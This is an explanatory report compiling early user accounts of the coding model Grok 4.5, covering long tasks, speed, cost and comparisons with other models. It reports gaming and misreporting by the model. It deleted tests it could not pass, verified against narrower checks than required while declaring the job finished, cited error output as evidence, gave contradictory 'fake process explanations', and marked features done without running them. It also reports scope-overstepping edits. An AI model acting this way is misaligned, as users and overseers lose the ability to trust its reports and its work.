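Early users, almost all of them programmers, mostly agreed that Grok 4.5 was fast and cheap for what it did. They disagreed about whether they could leave it to work on long tasks unsupervised.

On launch day, Cursor staff opened a forum thread, *Share your Thoughts on Grok 4.5!*, and asked users what they did with the model beyond coding, how it handled long, multi-step tasks, and how it compared with Composer. They wrote that this kind of work is "exactly what's hardest to capture in a benchmark". They also said that Cursor and SpaceXAI had trained the model to investigate problems, recover from mistakes and verify results before finishing a task.

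The thread had at least 176 posts. In a sample of about 75, four users described a job with several steps, and nobody described a use outside software. Most of the others wrote about billing, bugs or the delay in the EU. By a rough count, nine users liked the model and five did not.

| Job | Length | Set-up in Cursor | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting up oversized Python files | Not given | GPT-5.5 directs, Grok 4.5 does most of the work | One file cut from 2,200 lines to 240 |
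| Planning changes and repairing failures | A morning, then an evening and a day | Grok 4.5 plans and repairs, Composer 2.5 writes | Fixed bugs that Composer 2.5 could not |
| Modernising a content management system | Not given | Grok 4.5 directs other agents and writes tests and documentation | Small, precise edits, and one wrong correction |
| Turning spoken ideas into a plan and building it | Not given | Grok 4.5 for bigger tasks only | Good plans, but cost limits its use |

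The user with the Python files was surprised that Grok 4.5 wrote scripts in the terminal to move whole blocks of code into new files, then repaired what broke. It reorganised about 6,000 lines this way with fewer than 100 lines of direct edits, a good example of the creative tool use that Cursor advertised. But the user had also set up a separate agent to check the work, and that agent made Grok 4.5 write more than 100 further lines before everything ran. Because the separate agent did the final check, this case doesn't show that Grok 4.5 verifies its own results.

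The content management project, which a user described later in the thread, is the best forum example of the model recovering from a mistake. Programmers keep separate lines of work, called branches, in a project's history. Grok 4.5 detected that it was on a protected branch, created a new one, moved its changes there and submitted them for review, all without being asked. Another time, it switched branches when it was already on the right one. The user was happy to accept such errors in return for the model's initiative, but warned that others might not want so much of it.

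### Complete work and literal work

Users disagreed most about how well the model understood a request. *From Doing to Tending* (2026), published four days after the launch, reported a favorable test. It came from Every, which publishes newsletters about AI and sells AI tools. Mike Taylor, who works there, found that Grok 4.5 followed all the steps of the assignment and returned a polished result, while Opus 4.8 stopped early or skipped parts. He therefore put Grok 4.5 slightly ahead.

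Taylor's colleague Kieran Klaassen was less impressed. He ran the model through Every's procedure for planning, building and reviewing a project, and placed it between the older Opus 4.5 and 4.6. Every's staff also had it build a voice-interview form, which worked, and a neighbourhood map app, which was a little less sharp than the latest models' work. Taylor rated its slides around the level of Opus 4.6 or 4.7. The newsletter recommends Grok 4.5 for long assignments where speed, price and follow-through matter more than a slight gain in quality. Every doesn't say how long any of its tests took, so we can't tell how much of that advice is based on long assignments.

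By contrast, a macOS developer on Cursor's forum found that requests had to be extremely explicit, and that even then the model tended to complete them literally, without considering unusual cases or the existing code. The developer also found its plans shallower than Composer 2.5's, which usually gave enough context to be trustworthy.

The two accounts can both be right, because literal completion helps when an assignment spells out every step but hurts when the user expects the model to fill in the gaps. A video review by the programmer Forrest Knight fits this explanation. According to YouTube Summaries' *Grok 4.5 (Cursor) Coding Review* (2026), Knight asked for a browser game written in Rust. Grok 4.5 wrote all of it in Rust, while Claude Code made a better-looking game but wrote the visible part in other languages.

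Other cases don't fit this pattern. One forum user asked for a rename, and Grok 4.5 also rewrote a calculation the user hadn't mentioned. The same user, who called the model "sloppy and hasty", pressed it about another answer, and it replied that it had guessed and then given "fake process explanations". That reply is weak evidence of what the model had done, since a model under pressure can make up an admission as easily as an explanation. But its two accounts contradicted each other, so the user couldn't rely on either.

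### Eighteen phases and a fight over the tests

The longest first-hand account comes from another thread on Cursor's forum, RayGraham's *Grok 4.5 really tires me out*. RayGraham chose a long, complex project to evaluate the model and used Grok 4.5 almost exclusively for seven to ten days. The project had a master plan with 18 phases and a detailed plan for each, and was just past halfway when RayGraham posted.

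RayGraham's complaints contradict almost every point of the behaviour that Cursor had advertised. RayGraham said Grok 4.5 guessed at solutions without looking at working code in the same project. When RayGraham asked for a plan to fix a problem, the model wrote a plan to investigate it, so the investigation would begin only after RayGraham had approved the plan. The model repeated mistakes even before Cursor had condensed the conversation, so lost history can't explain all of them. It deleted some tests when it couldn't get them to pass. RayGraham had to argue at length before the model traced the fault to its own code.

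Deleting a failing test looks like reward hacking, though one case can't show that training caused it. RayGraham had already written many rules for AI agents in that project, so missing instructions probably weren't the cause. A Cursor employee replied that Grok had "a lot of room to grow" in following instructions, and asked whether the chats were long, because Cursor limited the model to 256,000 tokens of context.

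The model's brevity, which SpaceXAI promoted as efficiency, also caused problems. RayGraham found its plans barely understandable, with many short fragments and few details, and worried that no other model could carry them out, which was a reason to stay with Grok 4.5 for the rest of the project despite the frustration. The forum user who had Composer 2.5 carry out Grok's plans reported no such problem, but those plans covered only a day or two of work. For larger changes, that user first had Opus 4.8 write longer documents, which Grok 4.5 then broke into plans.

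### One large feature, built twice

Most users compared Grok 4.5 with other models from memory, but *Grok 4.5 vs. Opus 5 coding comparison*, published by Kodus, which sells a code review tool, describes a controlled test. The author gave both models the same detailed request for a new feature, told them to work until they considered the goal complete, and did not intervene. The feature records coding sessions, removes secrets such as passwords, and makes past decisions available in later code reviews.

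| | Grok 4.5 in Grok Build | Opus 5 in Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 1 hour 8 minutes | 3 hours 27 minutes |
| Tool calls | 363 | 510 |
| Files changed | 100 | 174 |
| Estimated cost at API prices | $20 | $194 |
| The project's automated checks | Failed | Passed |
| Opened the new interface in a browser | No | Yes |
| Ready to merge | No | No |

Grok 4.5 checked its work, but against an easier standard than the request had set, and still submitted the job as finished. The request listed the commands that had to succeed before the job counted as done. When the command that checks the whole project's code failed, Grok 4.5 ran the checks on only the part it had changed. It ran eight selected groups of backend (server-side) tests instead of the full set of tests the request called for. It also attached the output of another command as evidence, although that output ended in an error.

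The author then tested both versions independently. Grok's version passed all 841 tests of the command-line program. Seven groups of tests failed in the full project, six because of the test environment and one because of Grok's code. No test covered the worst faults. Grok's version could stop an ordinary upload command from sending the developer's current work, and it could add files meant for the next change to the previous one. Opus 5's version could start a chain of repeated runs, each calling a model again, and it could bring decisions from one project into the review of another. Both versions let some secrets through.

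Opus 5 came closer to a usable result, but it cost almost ten times as much and took three times as long. Each model ran the single task once, and the author warns that a second run could turn out differently. The cost figures are also rough. Grok Build counted about 620,000 tokens, which would cost at most $7.44 even if all of them were output tokens billed at the higher rate for long requests. The $20 estimate must therefore be too high or include text that the count left out.

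Kodus has a commercial reason to show that agents' code needs review. But the author also had Kodus' review tool and two rival tools check both versions, and ranked Kodus' tool last, which makes the account more credible.

The author uses both models almost every day, usually in short exchanges directed by a person, and often notices little difference between them. The difference appeared only when the models worked alone for hours, so someone who tries Grok 4.5 on small jobs for an afternoon could easily miss it.

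### Bugs that the model's own tests missed

The same kind of fault appeared in shorter projects. AkitaOnRails had each model build a complete chat application, with tests, from one prompt. Grok 4.5 took 16 minutes and scored 87 out of 100, up from 72 for Grok 4.3. All 28 tests it wrote passed, even though the application sent every message to the language model twice.

The program added the user's new message to the stored conversation, then sent both the conversation and the new message, so the message was sent twice. Grok 4.5's test of that code didn't catch the mistake because it used a conversation that didn't yet contain the new message, although in the real program it always did. Given the same prompt, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sent the message before storing it and wrote a test that would have caught the mistake.

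The scores are less certain than the existence of the bug. While comparing GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-5.5, the blogger found faults in GPT-5.5's application that an earlier review had missed, and cut its score from 96 to 85. This 11-point correction is larger than the 7-point gap between Grok 4.5 and Fable 5, so a closer review could change the ranking again.

In a similar case from Knight's review, Grok 4.5 wrote a tool for managing software versions that passed its 24 tests but compared version numbers as text. Version 209.11 is newer than 209.9, but it sorts earlier as text because 1 comes before 9, so the tool could pick the wrong version. In another of Knight's projects, Grok 4.5 fixed a broken video preview within minutes after Claude Code had failed six or seven times. The summary of Knight's video misnames several models, so it isn't clear which version of Claude had failed.

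Even the solar system animation that SpaceXAI showcased on its launch page had a small bug of this kind. A user on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, reported that clicking on a planet centred the view on it, but clicking on the sun did nothing, and the next click on a planet moved the view to the sun.

### One legal account, and none from finance or science

Very few accounts describe using Grok 4.5 in the other fields that Cursor named. The forum sample, the early Hacker News discussion and about ten reviews contain one account of legal work and none of work in finance, science or engineering outside software.

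The legal account is a short comment by the Hacker News user rayiner, who tried the model on "a legal use case" and called the result excellent. Rayiner thought it matched Opus in quality, was much faster, and read like the work of a law student intern, which was better than starting from a blank page. The comment appeared less than 90 minutes after the discussion began, so the trial must have been short. Rayiner didn't say what the document was, how long the task took or whether anyone had checked the sources. An intern's draft is useful to a lawyer who plans to rewrite it, but it falls far short of the finished memo that Harvey's benchmark requires.

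Some reviewers offered advice about these fields without having worked in them. Handy AI's *Model Drop* advised against using Grok 4.5 for most finance, legal and research work, and for agents operating near live financial systems. It also advised regulated businesses not to use the model, which had no model card at the time. SpaceXAI published one on 14 July.

Without other accounts, Cursor's broadest claim for the model had almost no public support from users in its first weeks. People may still have used the model for such work without reporting it. Cursor asked its question on a code editor's forum, which has few accountants or chemists, and lawyers and bankers have good reasons not to post their clients' work in public.

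### Speed, and what the work cost

Early users most often praised the model's speed. The Hacker News user redox99 estimated about 90 tokens a second, slightly more than the 80 that SpaceXAI claimed. In *Notes on Grok 4.5*, Osmani cites about 110 from a public comparison and writes that speed matters because a programmer keeps watching a fast agent work instead of turning to something else. In Osmani's own tests, the model struggled with repeatedly scrambled Rubik's cubes. Osmani recommends it for fast, cost-sensitive work where mistakes matter less.

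The speed did not always last. In mid-July, *Cursor Grok 4.5 seems quite slow* reported a noticeable drop in speed since the night before, along with notices of high demand. In *Cursor Grok 4.5 Fast has been unusable for the past two days*, alexcreator1 found that the model hung on a project where Composer 2.5 still worked normally. Cursor staff attributed the problems to technical incidents, so these reports reflect crowded servers more than the model itself, but the delays still affect jobs that take several hours.

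Opinions on cost ranged from "incredibly cheap" to "insanely expensive", partly because of a billing problem. Cursor's subscriptions include one allowance for its own models and a smaller one for other companies' models, which a user put at about $1,200 and $450 a month on the most expensive plan. Grok 4.5 was supposed to use the larger allowance, but for many people it first used the smaller one, and one user hit a limit two and a half hours after the release. A staff member wrote soon afterwards that this should now be fixed. Another bug remained, in which Grok 4.5 started agents that were GPT models and used up the smaller allowance.

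When the billing worked, a long job used little of a subscription's monthly allowance. DeepakNess reported in *Grok 4.5 first impressions* that about 13 million tokens used 2.6% of the allowance. Cursor was offering double usage that week, so the normal figure might be about 5%. At that rate, the allowance would cover about 250 million tokens a month, enough for about 33 jobs the size of the median SWE-Marathon attempt.

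### Who was testing, and under what conditions

In the first week, Cursor doubled the usage in its subscriptions, and Grok Build offered Grok 4.5 free to people who already paid for SuperGrok or X. Users forgive more mistakes when another attempt costs nothing. The early posts include few European opinions because of the delay in the EU.

Some of the people who wrote about the model had not chosen to use it. In the forum thread *Sloppy Cursor GROK 4.5*, a staff member admitted that a promotion had temporarily made it the default in new chats, even for people who had been using another model. The user who started the thread had been switched from Anthropic's Sonnet 5 without asking. Another user, who had turned the model off to avoid funding Musk's companies, complained that Cursor had turned it back on six times. Users like these may judge the model more harshly than people who were curious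 to try it, and the forum posts seldom show whether the writer chose it.

Several enthusiastic posts aren't based on any long task. Schmalbach, in *Grok is back*, argues that Grok deserves another look because of its price and its connection to Cursor, but hadn't yet run it on real projects. A review on falcao.org, written on launch day, praises the model for keeping to its instructions over many steps but doesn't name any job it did. Other comparisons used very small tasks. Rocky (2026), in *Grok 4.5, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, and Fable 5 tested*, describes one in which TryAI, a platform that offers several companies' models, had four models build apps that each fit in a single web page. Such tests can show speed and taste in design, but they are too short to show whether an agent will lose track of a plan.

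Anecdotes can also change as people repeat them. Osmani credits Grok 4.5 with choosing Apple's own tools for an iPhone app by Matt Holt, the developer of the Caddy web server, but Holt wrote on Hacker News that he had insisted on those tools himself. Holt didn't say which version of Grok he had used. He described hours or days of work but posted almost as soon as the discussion opened, so he may well have used an earlier model.

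Finally, users ran the model in different harnesses, including Cursor, Grok Build and, from late July, GitHub Copilot, where business customers could use it only if an administrator switched it on. Cursor gave the model half the context that SpaceXAI's API did. Staff also confirmed in the forum thread that Cursor had deliberately left out a tool that lets other models ask multiple-choice questions, which may partly explain complaints that the model guesses instead of asking.

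### Did opinions change after a few weeks?

Few users published a follow-up to their first impressions, and most who did had become more positive. The forum user who planned with Grok 4.5 and built with Composer 2.5 called the first morning "a very promising start". After working with Grok 4.5 in more depth that night and the next day, the user was "sold", mainly because the model had explored another service's API and written working code to connect to it almost on the first try.

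DeepakNess first tried Grok 4.5 on a few web pages on launch day and found the designs decent but not very good. DeepakNess's later post, *Using Composer 2.5 as the Worker inside Cursor*, describes using Grok 4.5 for most large tasks, in place of GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 or Fable 5. Grok 4.5 directs the work and Composer 2.5 does the heavy parts. Several of the satisfied users divided the work similarly, with a second model writing or checking the code. The most serious complaints came from RayGraham and the Kodus author, who each had Grok 4.5 handle a long project more or less alone.

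Those complaints continued with the next version. In August, Cursor's *Grok 4.6 is now Live!* promised more self-testing and verification on long jobs. A user who does long experimental work replied in *Share your Thoughts on Grok 4.6* that the new model was not significantly better for them. The user said that when one method failed, the model immediately tried another without finding out why, and the new method often avoided the real problem. The model would also stop, report that the result still didn't work and suggest a next step, although the user had told it to keep going.

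The same user had much more success building a web-based laboratory with Grok 4.6, which kept working through a long list of features. It still often marked features as finished without running them, and the result had small bugs. The kind of task may explain the difference. A web application can follow a plan made in advance, but in an experiment each step depends on understanding why the last one failed. Cursor now makes a similar promise about Grok 4.7, that it checks its own work and adjusts its approach.
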